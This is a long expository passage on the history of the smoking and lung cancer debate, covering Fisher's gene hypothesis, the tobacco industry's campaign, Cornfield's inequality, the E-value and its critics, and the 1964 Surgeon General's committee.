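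The same kind of selection undermined evidence that favored the companies. The American Tobacco Company compared its own employees, who smoked heavily, with the general population and found no increase in deaths. But people with jobs are healthier on average than the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and the company had no record of which employees smoked. The Surgeon General's committee later rejected these studies for "major defects", according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*.

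### Inhalers and women

Fisher concentrated on a result that Doll and Hill had published but could not explain. Inhaling was slightly less common among their lung cancer patients than among the controls. Fisher obtained the original counts and, in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959), compared men who smoked similar amounts. Of the 38 men who smoked at most four cigarettes a day and did not inhale, 17 had lung cancer. At the same rate, 10.7 of the 24 inhalers who smoked that amount would have had it, but only 7 did. Over all five levels of smoking, he expected about 445 cancer patients among the inhalers and found 399, a shortfall of 10 per cent. Chance would produce such a difference only about once in a hundred times.

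He then asked why the Medical Research Council had not told the public that inhaling prevents lung cancer. He argued that if the researchers treated one association as causal, they had to treat the other the same way. This was a fair challenge to anyone who inferred causes from statistical significance alone. But the two associations differed greatly in size. Doll and Hill's percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.8 for inhaling, compared with 14 for smoking, and it takes far less bias to move an odds ratio from 1 to 0.8 than from 1 to 14. When Doll and Hill compared the lung cancer patients with all the other patients they had interviewed, and allowed for age and sex, the difference in inhaling was no larger than chance would often produce.

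Fisher also thought that equal numbers of inhalers among lung cancer patients and controls would be enough to disprove the theory. That would be true only if people could accurately report how deeply they inhaled and if deeper inhaling put more smoke where the cancers start, and neither was known. Later studies found that lung cancer patients inhaled more often than controls. This greatly weakened the objection, since the 1950 result on inhaling had not held up while the association with smoking had.

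The objection that smoking had spread fastest among women, while lung cancer had increased most among men, was older and lasted longer. Fisher wrote in 1957 that, because of this contrast, the theory that more smoking explained the rise in lung cancer was "not even tenable". The reply depended on *latency*, the time between the start of an exposure and the disease it causes. Men had taken up cigarettes in large numbers a generation before women, so they would fall ill first. If so, women's death rates would eventually rise steeply too, and in the following decades they did. Burch (1977), in *The Biology of Cancer*, still objected that the recorded increases in men and women had been remarkably simultaneous, although women had started smoking some 30 years later. Better diagnosis could explain some of that, since it would have raised the recorded figures for both sexes at once.

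### Too many diseases

By 1958 the cohort studies had linked smoking to so many causes of death that Berkson thought something must be wrong with them. He asked: "What disease does cigarette smoking not cause?" Poole, in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, reprints figures from Hammond and Horn's 1958 report that show what troubled him:

| Cause of death | Smokers' rate divided by non-smokers' | Extra deaths per 100,000 smokers a year |
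|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 10.7 | 94 |
| Respiratory diseases other than cancer | 2.9 | 39 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 1.9 | 10 |
| Coronary artery disease | 1.7 | 363 |
| Cancers at sites not listed separately | 1.0 | 0 |
| Accidents, violence and suicide | 0.9 | −6 |

It is sensible to suspect a hidden fault when a study finds that smokers die more often of nearly everything. The study may have recruited unusually sick smokers, or smokers may differ from other people in many ways besides smoking. But the smokers' death rate from accidents, violence and suicide was slightly lower than the non-smokers', and a general bias towards recruiting dying smokers would not have multiplied lung cancer deaths by more than ten while leaving some other cancers unchanged.

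Cornfield and colleagues replied that lung cancer stood out clearly when one looked at ratios instead of differences. Poole calls their arguments for preferring ratios specious. He thinks Berkson's count of extra deaths, of which coronary disease made up the largest part, gave a more accurate overall picture. Berkson also reasoned correctly that either the studies had a serious flaw or smoking caused many diseases, but he chose the wrong alternative. Poole suspects that the reply's emphasis on ratios delayed agreement that smoking causes heart disease, which the Surgeon General did not state without qualification until 1979. The weaker evidence on heart disease would have caused some delay anyway.

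There was never a good reason to expect a single cause to produce only one disease. Tobacco smoke contains many substances, and the blood carries some of them around the body. The London smog of December 1952 had caused deaths from heart disease, bronchitis and pneumonia. Hill included specificity among his viewpoints but warned against relying on it too much.

### The demand for an experiment

Fisher had done more than anyone to make randomisation the basis of experiments, starting in agriculture. In 1957 he argued that any association observed without an experiment might instead exist because the supposed effect is the cause, or because a third factor produces both.

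As an example of the first, he suggested that an early cancer, or chronic inflammation before it, might irritate the lungs and lead people to smoke for relief. This was not plausible for lung cancer, because most patients had started smoking decades before their first symptoms. The irritation would have had to begin in adolescence, last for most of their lives without being noticed, and be worse in the people who went on to smoke more. The second possibility, a common cause such as a gene, was harder to exclude.

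Several of Fisher's opponents accepted his point about experiments. Lilienfeld agreed that properly designed human experiments were the only certain way to establish an association between a disease and a characteristic, but added that researchers could rarely do them. Korteweg thought mathematical proof would never be possible. Before acting against smoking, he wanted strong evidence that it was an important cause and good reason to think that the main cause was very unlikely to be something else. The available evidence could meet this standard, which was lower than Fisher's.

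*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* concludes that only a randomised trial lasting from youth to old age could have ruled out a hidden constitutional cause completely. The closest substitute was a study of pairs of identical twins in which only one twin smoked. It was not published until 1996, and it found more lung cancer among the twins who smoked. The nearest thing to such a trial was the American Lung Health Study, which randomly assigned 5,887 smokers to either a programme to help them stop or their usual care. In 2005, after about 14 years of follow-up, researchers reported 8.8 deaths per 1,000 people a year in the programme group and 10.4 in the usual-care group, even though many people in the programme had kept smoking. Anyone who insisted on a trial before accepting that smoking kills would therefore have had to wait until about half a century after Fisher's letters.

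Fisher was right that an association alone does not prove a cause, and that too much confidence can discourage research into other explanations. But he gave little weight to whether an explanation fit the rest of the evidence or was merely possible.

### The companies' campaign

Fisher and Berkson published their doubts in scientific journals, while the cigarette companies needed to reassure their customers. In mid-December 1953 the heads of all but one of the major American companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to 15 December, while TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates it to the 14th and names Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, as the organiser. The companies brought in the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, whose memorandum of 24 December described "a serious problem of public relations".

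The firm's founder, John Hill (no relation to the statistician), persuaded the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Paying for research would let the companies draw attention to scientists who doubted the link. SourceWatch's *Health and Morality* describes how Hill also coached them on their reply to the public. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. The companies said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not harmful to health. They also promised to put people's health before every other business consideration and to pay for research under a scientist of national reputation.

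The cigarette companies chose Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had earlier run the organisation that became the American Cancer Society, as scientific director of the new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran. In *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory*, a speech to a cancer association in Rochester, New York, Little (1960) put the committee's research grants so far at about $3.5 million.

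He spent most of his speech listing disagreements among researchers. Their estimates of smokers' risk ranged from no higher than non-smokers' to 36 times as high, and their estimates of the share of lung cancer due to smoking ranged from under 10 per cent to 90 per cent. He argued that these guesses could not all be right, so nobody could say which one was. But researchers can disagree about the size of an effect and still agree that it exists. By 1964, 23 of the 25 case-control studies had found a statistically significant positive association.

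Little also pointed to differences in lung cancer rates that needed explaining. Americans smoked 30 per cent more cigarettes per head than the British but had less than half the lung cancer death rate of England and Wales. British emigrants to South Africa and New Zealand had more lung cancer than white people born there, who smoked at least as much. These differences suggested that other causes, such as polluted air, also contributed, or that people smoked their cigarettes differently. They did not explain why smokers got more lung cancer than non-smokers in the same country. Little repeated the objections about inhaling and about the number of diseases linked to smoking. He wrongly attributed the inhaling result to Doll and Hill's study of doctors, when it came from their study of hospital patients.

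### Private opinions and industry money

Some company scientists privately reached a different conclusion. In February 1953, ten months before the Plaza meeting, Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for the company. He concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between long, heavy smoking and lung cancer. Three scientists from the British tobacco industry, Bentley, Felton and Reid, toured American companies and laboratories in 1958 and met members of Little's scientific advisory board. They reported that, with one exception, the people they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer, at least in the sense that it is a necessary link in some chain of events leading to the disease. In 1962 Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, described the evidence against cigarettes as overwhelming and the contrary evidence as scant.

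These documents show that companies told the public there was no proof while their own experts, or experts they consulted, thought the case was strong. We cannot tell from them what every executive believed, and Teague was summarising research that anyone could read.

Little had the plainest financial interest of the main sceptics, since the companies' committee employed him from 1954. Fisher was a paid consultant in the late 1950s to the Tobacco Manufacturers' Standing Committee, which British companies had set up in 1956. According to SourceWatch's *Joseph Berkson*, Berkson received a special-projects grant from the Council for Tobacco Research. Little's committee took that name only in 1964, so a grant under that name would have come after Berkson's main papers on smoking. Berkson had also served on the American Cancer Society's statistics committee.

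The payments are a reason to check the sceptics' claims carefully, but they do not make the claims wrong. Berkson's work on hospital bias was correct, and he published it in 1946, before the tobacco companies had any use for it. Fisher's consultancy does not weaken his argument about hidden causes. The money more clearly affected which arguments the public heard. The historian Rothstein describes how many laboratory scientists and doctors sincerely refused to accept statistical associations as evidence of cause, and how the industry adopted their view.

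### What doctors believed

In 1960 a poll for the American Cancer Society found that only about a third of American doctors considered cigarette smoking a major cause of lung cancer. The rest did not necessarily reject the link, since some may have thought smoking a minor cause. The poll also found that 43 per cent of the doctors smoked cigarettes regularly, which may have made the evidence less welcome to them.

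British medical institutions had moved further by then. In 1957 the Medical Research Council declared that the most reasonable interpretation of the evidence was direct cause and effect. A note in the British Medical Journal that year called for modern publicity to make the public understand the danger, and it provoked Fisher's first letter. The Royal College of Physicians also concluded in 1962 that smoking causes lung cancer. Official statements are a poor guide to what ordinary doctors thought, but Doll recalled that many doctors in his study were giving up smoking because of its findings.

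Cornfield and his co-authors thought doctors and the public would already have accepted the same evidence about a new product. But smoking was a familiar habit, and it supported a large industry "skilled in the arts of mass persuasion".

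## Could a hidden cause explain the link? From Fisher's gene hypothesis to the E-value

In his letters of 1957, Ronald Fisher proposed that a person's genes might both incline them to smoke and make them prone to lung cancer. Smokers would then get the disease more often even if tobacco were harmless, and quitting would not protect them. Fisher thought this reasonable because strains of mice differ in how often they get various cancers, and the gene for blood group A makes stomach cancer more likely. He accepted that genes could not explain the rise in lung cancer, only why smokers got it more often than non-smokers.

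Fisher also thought that the dose-response relationship, and the lower risk among people who had quit, added nothing to the case against tobacco, because anything that explained the main association might explain these facts too. People with a strong inherited liking for cigarettes would presumably smoke more, and people with a weak one would find it easier to stop.

### Fisher's twins

Fisher's hypothesis required the same genes to influence who smokes and to cause lung cancer. He had evidence only about the link between genes and smoking. He compared identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half. If genes influence smoking, identical twins should have more similar smoking habits.

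In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), Fisher reported on pairs of male German twins. Seven weeks later, in *Cancer and Smoking* (1958), he added data on female twins that Eliot Slater of the Maudsley Hospital in London had sent him.

| Twins | Pairs | Pairs with different smoking habits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| German men, identical | 51 | 12 | 24% |
| German men, fraternal | 31 | 16 | 52% |
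| Slater's female twins, identical | 53 | 9 | 17% |
| Slater's female twins, fraternal | 18 | 9 | 50% |

A columnist in the *New Scientist*, writing as "Geminus", objected that identical twins might copy each other more than fraternal twins do. Fisher could check this with Slater's data, because 27 of the identical pairs had grown up apart. Only 4 of those 27 pairs differed in their smoking, compared with 5 of the 26 pairs raised together. If copying explained why identical twins smoked alike, the separated twins should have differed more often, so this was a good answer to the objection, though the numbers are small.

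Fisher had fair evidence that genes influence smoking, but none that these genes cause lung cancer. He wrote that genetically different groups "would be expected to differ in cancer incidence". This is plausible, but the difference could have been tiny, or non-smokers could have been at greater risk.

### Cornfield's inequality

Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues replied in 1959 by asking how much more common the hidden factor would have to be among smokers. They imagined that smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers only because more of them produced some "hormone X". The proportion producing it would then have to be at least nine times as high among smokers as among non-smokers (appendix passage reprinted in Schield, 1999, *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions*).

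The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have the hidden factor and p₀ the share of non-smokers who have it. People with the factor get lung cancer at a rate a, and people without it get lung cancer at a lower rate b. Smoking itself does nothing. The two groups then have these rates:

Smokers: p₁a + (1 − p₁)b

Non-smokers: p₀a + (1 − p₀)b

Their ratio is the observed relative risk, r. Rearranging gives

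p₁/p₀ = r + (b / ap₀) × [r(1 − p₀) − (1 − p₁)]

Since r is greater than 1 and the factor is more common among smokers, r(1 − p₀) is larger than 1 − p₁. The part in square brackets is therefore positive, so p₁/p₀ must be greater than r. If nobody without the factor got lung cancer, b would be zero and the two ratios would be equal. Any cancers among people without the factor bring the rates for smokers and non-smokers closer together, so the factor has to be even more unevenly spread between the two groups to produce the same r.

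Suppose that 5 per cent of non-smokers have the hidden factor. For the factor to produce a ninefold relative risk, more than 45 per cent of smokers must have it. The required share is 53 per cent if the factor multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 100. If it multiplies the risk by only ten, it cannot produce the ninefold association, because the relative risk would be 6.9 even if every smoker had it. A factor that more than one in nine non-smokers have also cannot produce it, because more than 100 per cent of smokers would need to have it.

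The derivation assumes that the factor is either present or absent and that it raises the risk equally in smokers and non-smokers. It also assumes that the ninefold figure is accurate, so it does not address Berkson's objections about who joined the studies.

Poole points out that later writers often credit Cornfield with a second proof, that the hidden factor must also multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least r. The summary of the 1959 paper makes this claim, but the appendix proves only the condition on smoking. Irwin Bross supplied a rough demonstration in 1967 and James Schlesselman a formal one in 1978. The claim is true because the smokers' rate cannot be higher than a, which it reaches if all of them have the factor, and the non-smokers' rate cannot be lower than b, so the ratio of the two rates cannot be more than a/b.

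### How much this damaged Fisher's case

Fisher had no estimate of the number that Cornfield's inequality required and, according to Schield, he never replied. Schield argues that Fisher needed a ninefold difference and had shown only a twofold one, 51 per cent against 24 per cent. This comparison is a mistake because those percentages measure how often twins differ in their smoking, not how many smokers carry a particular gene.

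The inequality also weakens Fisher's dismissal of the dose-response. To explain the death rates that Doll and Hill found among British doctors, a gene would have to be at least 8 times as common among light smokers as among non-smokers, 20 times as common among moderate smokers and 32 times as common among heavy smokers, so no more than about 3 per cent of non-smokers could carry it. The gene would also have to predict very accurately how many cigarettes a man smokes. That is possible in principle, but it is a much stronger claim than Fisher's suggestion that smokers and non-smokers differ somewhat in their genes.

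Cornfield and his co-authors could not prove that no such factor existed, but they said that nobody had found or suggested one. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum, whom Schield quotes, thought their real advance was to replace the general warning that hidden causes can explain associations with a statement about how large the hidden bias would have to be in a particular study.

Lilienfeld, one of the co-authors, had looked for psychological differences between smokers and non-smokers. The largest was in the share who answered "Very often" when asked whether they ever felt like smashing things for no good reason. This answer, which Bross later called the bad temper variable, was 2.6 times as common among smokers, far too little to explain relative risks of 5, 10 or more for lung cancer. Lilienfeld thought a trait like this might explain the weaker association between smoking and coronary disease,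 where the relative risk was about 1.7.

Poole uses differences instead of ratios to show that bad temper could not explain the whole link between smoking and coronary disease. In the notation above, a hidden factor that explains the whole link produces a difference in risk of (p₁ − p₀) × (a − b). Since a − b cannot be more than 1, the share of people with the factor must differ between smokers and non-smokers by at least as much as the risk does. Bad temper affected 18 of 903 smokers and 7 of 903 non-smokers, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. In Hammond and Horn's study, smokers' risk of dying of coronary disease was 1.3 percentage points higher than non-smokers'. Even if coronary disease had killed every bad-tempered man in the study and nobody else, bad temper would not quite have accounted for the difference. Cornfield and his colleagues had derived the formula for differences but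 thought it led to no useful conclusion.

### From the inequality to the E-value

A *sensitivity analysis* calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away an association. Cornfield's inequality was an early example. Bross developed the idea in 1967 in a reply to K. A. Brownlee, who was still defending Fisher's hypothesis after the Surgeon General's 1964 report.

In 1983 Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin showed how to combine such a calculation with adjustment for measured confounders. Researchers assume how common a hidden yes-or-no factor is, how strongly it affects who gets the treatment, and how strongly it affects the outcome in treated and untreated people. They then recalculate the treatment's effect and repeat the calculation with other assumptions. This shows directly how the answer changes, but it requires several guesses at once.

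Rosenbaum later reduced the guesses to one. His bounds apply to pairs of people who look alike on everything measured, where one is exposed and the other is not. He supposed that hidden differences could make one member's odds of exposure up to Γ (gamma) times the other's. If Γ is 1, chance alone decides who is exposed, as in a randomised trial. For example, a study might have 100 pairs of one smoker and one non-smoker, with exactly one man in each pair dead of lung cancer, and the dead man might be the smoker in 90 of them. With Γ at 3, hidden differences alone could account for about 75 such pairs on average, so 90 would be very surprising. With Γ at 6, they could account for about 86, which is close enough to 90 that hidden differences and chance could explain the association.

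Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele returned to Cornfield's approach in 2016 and combined the condition on the exposure and the condition on the disease in one formula. Ding gives the proof for a yes-or-no factor in his textbook, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Let s be the number of times as common the factor is among smokers as among non-smokers, and d the number of times it multiplies the risk of disease. If smoking has no effect, the observed relative risk is

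r = [p₁(d − 1) + 1] / [p₁(d − 1)/s + 1]

This fraction grows as p₁ grows, so it is largest when every smoker has the factor. Setting p₁ to 1 gives the *bounding factor*, the largest relative risk that a confounder of this strength can produce:

sd / (s + d − 1)

A confounder that is five times as common among smokers and multiplies the risk of lung cancer by five can produce a relative risk of at most 25/9, or about 2.8. The limit is below five because some non-smokers also have the factor. Ding and VanderWeele proved that this limit also holds for hidden factors with many levels, so it covers a combination of several genes.

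The *E-value*, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, is the least strength of association that an unmeasured confounder must have with both exposure and disease to explain away an observed relative risk. To find it, set s and d to the same value, w. The bounding factor becomes w²/(2w − 1), which must be at least as large as the observed relative risk, RR. Solving the quadratic gives

E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

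For a relative risk below 1, the researcher first takes its inverse. For an odds ratio, the formula works unchanged if the disease is rare. If 15 per cent or more of people have the outcome, the 2025 tutorial *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio first. An odds ratio of 4 therefore gives an E-value of 7.5 for a rare disease and 3.4 for a common one.

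### A relative risk of 10.73 and one of 1.2

Ding's textbook calculates the E-value for Hammond and Horn's study. Lung cancer killed 397 of 78,954 smokers and 51 of 108,829 non-smokers, so the relative risk, unadjusted for age, was 10.73. The E-value is 10.73 + √(10.73 × 9.73), or 20.95. The lower limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the relative risk is 8.02, which gives an E-value of 15.52.

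A gene could therefore explain the whole association if it were 21 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21. A gene only 12 times as common among smokers would have to multiply the risk by 93, and one 10 times as common could not produce the association whatever its effect on cancer. These figures assume that every smoker has the gene, which is the most favourable case for Fisher. If only half of smokers had it, the gene in the first example would produce a relative risk of 7.4.

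Cigarettes would still have been harmful if confounding had explained only part of the link. Dividing the observed relative risk by the bounding factor gives the smallest true effect that could remain. For the confounder with both ratios equal to five, this is 10.73 divided by 2.8, so smoking would still multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least 3.8.

A relative risk of 1.2, which is typical of many studies of diet or pollution, gives an E-value of 1.2 + √(1.2 × 0.2), or 1.7. Exposed and unexposed people often differ that much in income, exercise or smoking, and these factors can easily change the risk of a disease by 70 per cent. It is therefore hard to be confident that no such factor was left out.

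A low E-value does not mean that confounding produced the association. The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, in a commentary that Schield quotes on a web page about Cornfield, complained that people had reversed the 1959 argument by dismissing any relative risk below 3. He thought small relative risks needed more support from repeated studies and other kinds of evidence, such as experiments on mechanisms. For example, *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026) compares death rates in American counties at air pollution levels of 5 and 9 micrograms per cubic metre and finds a ratio of 1.089, with an E-value of only 1.40. Even an effect this small would matter because so many people breathe the air, but this ratio alone cannot show that the effect is real.

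### What became of the gene hypothesis

Researchers eventually tested both parts of Fisher's hypothesis. *Genetic component of lung cancer* describes a study of 15,924 pairs of male American twins who had served in the Second World War. If genes strongly influenced lung cancer, both twins should have died of it more often in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs. The study did not find this, even though identical twins were also more likely to share their smoking habits. The ratio for identical to fraternal pairs was 0.75, with a confidence interval from 0.35 to 1.6, which is wide enough to allow for a modest genetic effect.

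In 2008 three research groups found genetic variants of the kind Fisher had imagined. The variants lie on chromosome 15, in genes for the receptors through which nicotine acts on nerve cells. Among smokers, each copy is associated with roughly one extra cigarette a day and raises the odds of lung cancer by about 30 per cent. Someone with two copies has between 1.7 and 1.8 times the odds of someone with none.

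Fisher was therefore right that some genes affect both smoking and lung cancer. But a factor that multiplies the risk by 1.8 cannot produce a relative risk above 1.8, even if every smoker has two copies and no non-smoker has any. Smokers and non-smokers actually differ far less than that, because the variants mostly influence how much smokers smoke and have little effect on whether people start. Later studies also found little or no association between the variants and lung cancer in people who had never smoked. The variants probably raise the risk mainly by making smokers take in more smoke, which would be further evidence that smoking causes lung cancer.

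A defender of Fisher could still argue that many undiscovered genes together explain the link, even if one gene cannot. Comparing identical twins when only one of them smokes can test this too, because if genes explained the whole association, the smokers would get lung cancer no more often than their twins. Kaprio and Koskenvuo, in *Cigarette smoking as a cause of lung cancer and coronary heart disease*, note that the first such studies found only small differences in deaths. Few pairs of identical twins differ in smoking, and fewer still include someone with lung cancer, so small studies could easily have missed an effect.

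In a much larger Nordic study, researchers followed 115,407 twins for a median of 28.5 years and recorded 1,508 lung cancers. In identical pairs where only one twin had ever smoked, the twins who had smoked developed lung cancer at 5.4 times the rate of their co-twins (confidence interval 2.1 to 14). In fraternal pairs the ratio was 5.0. If shared genes had produced much of the association, the ratio should have been clearly lower in the identical pairs. Twins can still differ in their jobs or their drinking, and the interval is wide, but the result is very hard to reconcile with Fisher's hypothesis, which was about inherited constitution. Genes did influence which of the twins who smoked developed lung cancer, but this is compatible with smoking as the cause, since people may differ in how well they withstand the same smoke.

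### Criticism of the E-value

The E-value spread quickly through medical journals, and John Ioannidis and others soon criticised it. One complaint is that it adds no information, because anyone can calculate it from the relative risk. Ding partly agrees. For large relative risks, the E-value is close to twice the relative risk. But he argues that it is still useful because it measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the link.

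Deciding whether an E-value is large is harder. *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index and the risk*, a 2026 study of pre-eclampsia in older mothers, reports an E-value of 1.73 and describes the result as moderately robust. But 1.73 corresponds to a relative risk of about 1.2, and many ordinary confounders are that strong. The E-value also depends on what the researchers have already adjusted for. A value of 2 is more reassuring in a study that adjusted for income, smoking and diet than in one that adjusted only for age.

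VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, reply that they never proposed a cut-off. They advise researchers to compare the E-value with the associations of confounders measured in their own study or in earlier ones. If the strongest known risk factor multiplies the risk of disease by 1.5, a hidden one with a ratio of 4 seems less likely. Ding mentions a similar method but knows of no formal justification for it, and a hidden factor may be stronger than any known one.

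Critics also worried that people would report E-values without thinking about them, and there is good evidence that many do. VanderWeele and Mathur discuss a review by Blum, Tan and Ioannidis of 87 articles that used E-values. Only 34 articles named a specific unmeasured confounder, and 33 gave the E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence limit. Among the studies whose authors thought confounding unlikely to affect their results, at least a quarter had an E-value of 1 for the confidence limit, which means that the data were compatible with no association even without an unmeasured confounder.

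Researchers still use the E-value mechanically. *Causal Inference of Blood Pressure Reduction and Coronary Heart Disease Risk* (2026) gives an E-value of 1.96 for its estimate and 2.18 for the lower confidence limit. This is impossible, because the lower limit is closer to 1 and must have a smaller E-value. The paper then compares 2.18 with figures such as 0.108 for age and concludes that no measured risk factor is as strong. But the figure for age is a share of variation explained, which is on a different scale from a ratio of risks.

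VanderWeele and Mathur accept that authors misuse the E-value and suspect that authors tend to report it when it is large. They think journals should fix this by requiring some sensitivity analysis in every observational study that aims to show a cause. In a comparison set of 69 papers from the same journals, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding. Routinely reporting a sensitivity analysis is probably better than ignoring the problem, although it may give authors an excuse to stop looking for the actual confounder. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) tries out language models for this work, including suggesting confounders a study might have missed.

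The E-value also covers only confounding. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a 2025 review, advises researchers to check separately for errors in selection and measurement. In the tobacco debate, a high E-value would not have answered Berkson's objections about selection or doubts about the accuracy of death certificates. VanderWeele and Mathur add that several important missing confounders may together be strong enough to overcome even a large E-value.

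On the other hand, the formula can make an association look weaker than it is, because it assumes that every exposed person has the hidden factor. Bad temper was 2.6 times as common among smokers, and by the formula it could produce a relative risk of 1.2 if it raised the risk of a disease by only 37 per cent. But only 2 per cent of smokers were bad-tempered, and with the true frequencies, bad temper would have to multiply the risk by about 20 to produce the same relative risk. Ding describes this as a trade-off, since an exact calculation requires the researcher to guess how common the factor is as well as how strongly it is associated with the exposure and the disease. *Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) proposes an exact alternative to the E-value. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) extends the E-value to treatments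 that change during a study, so that researchers can see at which stage a hidden confounder would bias the result most.

None of these calculations shows whether a strong enough confounder exists. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) estimates the probability that confounding exceeds the E-value, which is closer to what a doctor or a government wants to know. But the estimate depends partly on how strong one expected hidden confounders to be before seeing the data, and Fisher and Cornfield would have disagreed about that.

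## How the Surgeon General's committee reached its verdict in 1964

Several official bodies had blamed cigarettes for lung cancer before the American government appointed a committee to decide the question. In 1956 the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and two federal research institutes formed a Study Group on Smoking and Health. After six conferences, the group declared in 1957 that the evidence established "beyond reasonable doubt" that cigarettes were a cause of epidermoid carcinoma, the type of lung cancer most clearly linked to smoking. The British Medical Research Council was more cautious that year, saying that cause and effect was the most reasonable interpretation and that air pollution might account for some cases.

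Burney quoted both statements in 1959. As Surgeon General he had said in July 1957 that excessive smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and he now called smoking the principal cause of the increase in the disease. The Royal College of Physicians went further in 1962, blaming cigarettes for bronchitis as well and saying that they probably contributed to coronary heart disease. But the College gave no explicit rules for inferring a cause from an association, as *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* points out, so it is hard to tell why it attributed some diseases to smoking and not others.

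In June 1961 four American health organisations asked President Kennedy for a commission on smoking. His officials hesitated, saying that experts still disagreed about how much lung cancer cigarettes caused. A year later Burney's successor, Luther Terry, announced that a committee would review all the evidence, which some campaigners took for another delay.

### Choosing the ten members

On 27 July 1962 Terry met representatives of medical societies, health charities, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette companies' trade association. They drew up a list of more than 150 scientists and doctors. Any organisation could strike out any name without giving a reason, according to the Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health* (1964), the committee's full report. They also removed anyone who had taken a public position on smoking. Terry then picked ten men from the remaining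 names.

This procedure excluded Hammond, Wynder and others who knew the studies best. Eight of the ten members were medical doctors, in fields such as surgery, pathology and pharmacology. The committee had only one epidemiologist, Leonard Schuman, and one statistician, William Cochran. The industry may also have vetoed able people whom it expected to be hostile. But because the companies had been free to reject any member, they could hardly complain afterwards that Terry had packed the committee. The committee invited the companies to submit evidence, and it thanked Little and Berkson for their help as well as Doll and Cornfield.

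Terry asked the members only to judge how serious the hazard was, and left recommendations for action to a later stage. They met nine times between November 1962 and December 1963, for two to four days at a time, and reviewed more than 7,000 articles, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. Subcommittees drafted conclusions, which the full committee debated and revised. The National Archives hold no formal minutes, so little is known about who argued for what.

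The committee weighed three kinds of evidence. In animal experiments, tobacco tar caused skin cancer in mice, but smoke had not produced lung cancer, except possibly in dogs. Clinical and autopsy studies found abnormal cells far more often in the airways of smokers than in those of non-smokers. Population studies compared disease and death among smokers and non-smokers. The committee considered all three essential but relied most on the population studies to decide whether cigarettes cause lung cancer in people.

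### What "cause" meant

Before applying any test, the Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health debated in *Criteria for Judgment* whether to use "factor", "determinant" or "cause". They thought "factor" was too loose, because something can vary with a disease without producing it. They chose "cause" because it was the usual word and conveyed that the agent really had an effect.

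The committee called smoking a cause of lung cancer even though it is neither sufficient nor necessary for the disease, since most smokers never get lung cancer and some non-smokers do. The members expected most diseases to come from several causes acting together, such as smoke and an inherited susceptibility. This answered critics who thought the case against cigarettes would fail unless smoking were the only cause of lung cancer.

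The committee also wrote that statistical methods cannot prove that an association is causal, and that causality is "a matter of judgment which goes beyond any statement of statistical probability". A significance test checks only whether chance could explain an association, so its result would be the same whether the association came from cigarettes or from a gene like the one Fisher proposed.

The members chose between explanations using five criteria: consistency, strength, specificity, temporal relationship and coherence. They did not regard any single criterion as sufficient, and they did not weight the criteria or say how much of each was enough.

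### The five criteria applied to lung cancer

An association is consistent if different methods of studying it lead to similar conclusions. The committee counted 29 case-control ("retrospective") studies, beginning with Müller's in 1939, and seven cohort ("prospective") studies. Some of the case-control studies used hospital patients as controls, and others used healthy people or people who had died of other diseases. Some researchers interviewed patients, while others wrote to relatives. A fault in one method could not have produced the association in all the studies.

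One partial exception was a study of women that Mills and Porter published in 1957. In it, 83 per cent of those with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 73 per cent of the comparison group, although heavy smokers were also more common among those with cancer. Only about half of the women's families had responded. The committee treated this study as an exception in its summary, but wrote in its chapter on cancer that all 29 studies found an association.

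Berkson had warned in 1955 that when every study gives the same answer, the statistical procedure itself may be producing it. The variety of methods made this unlikely, but the consistency of the results was not good evidence against a gene of the kind Fisher proposed, which would have affected every study, however well it was designed. The committee accepted this, saying it could hardly imagine a bias that acted everywhere unless people were born with it or acquired it early in life.

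The committee measured the strength of the association by the relative risk. The seven cohort studies included 1,123,000 men with usable smoking histories. Among those who smoked only cigarettes, 1,833 died of lung cancer, against 170.3 expected at the non-smokers' rates, which gives the pooled mortality ratio of 10.8. The committee described the separate studies' ratios as remarkably close, but they ranged from 4.9 to 20.2. By Cornfield's inequality, a hidden cause could fully explain even the lowest ratio only if it were nearly five times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found such a cause.

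The ratio also persisted with longer follow-up. In a study of government life insurance policyholders by Harold Dorn of the National Cancer Institute, it was 9.9 after three years and 12.0 after six. This was further evidence that the association did not come from recruiting smokers who were already ill.

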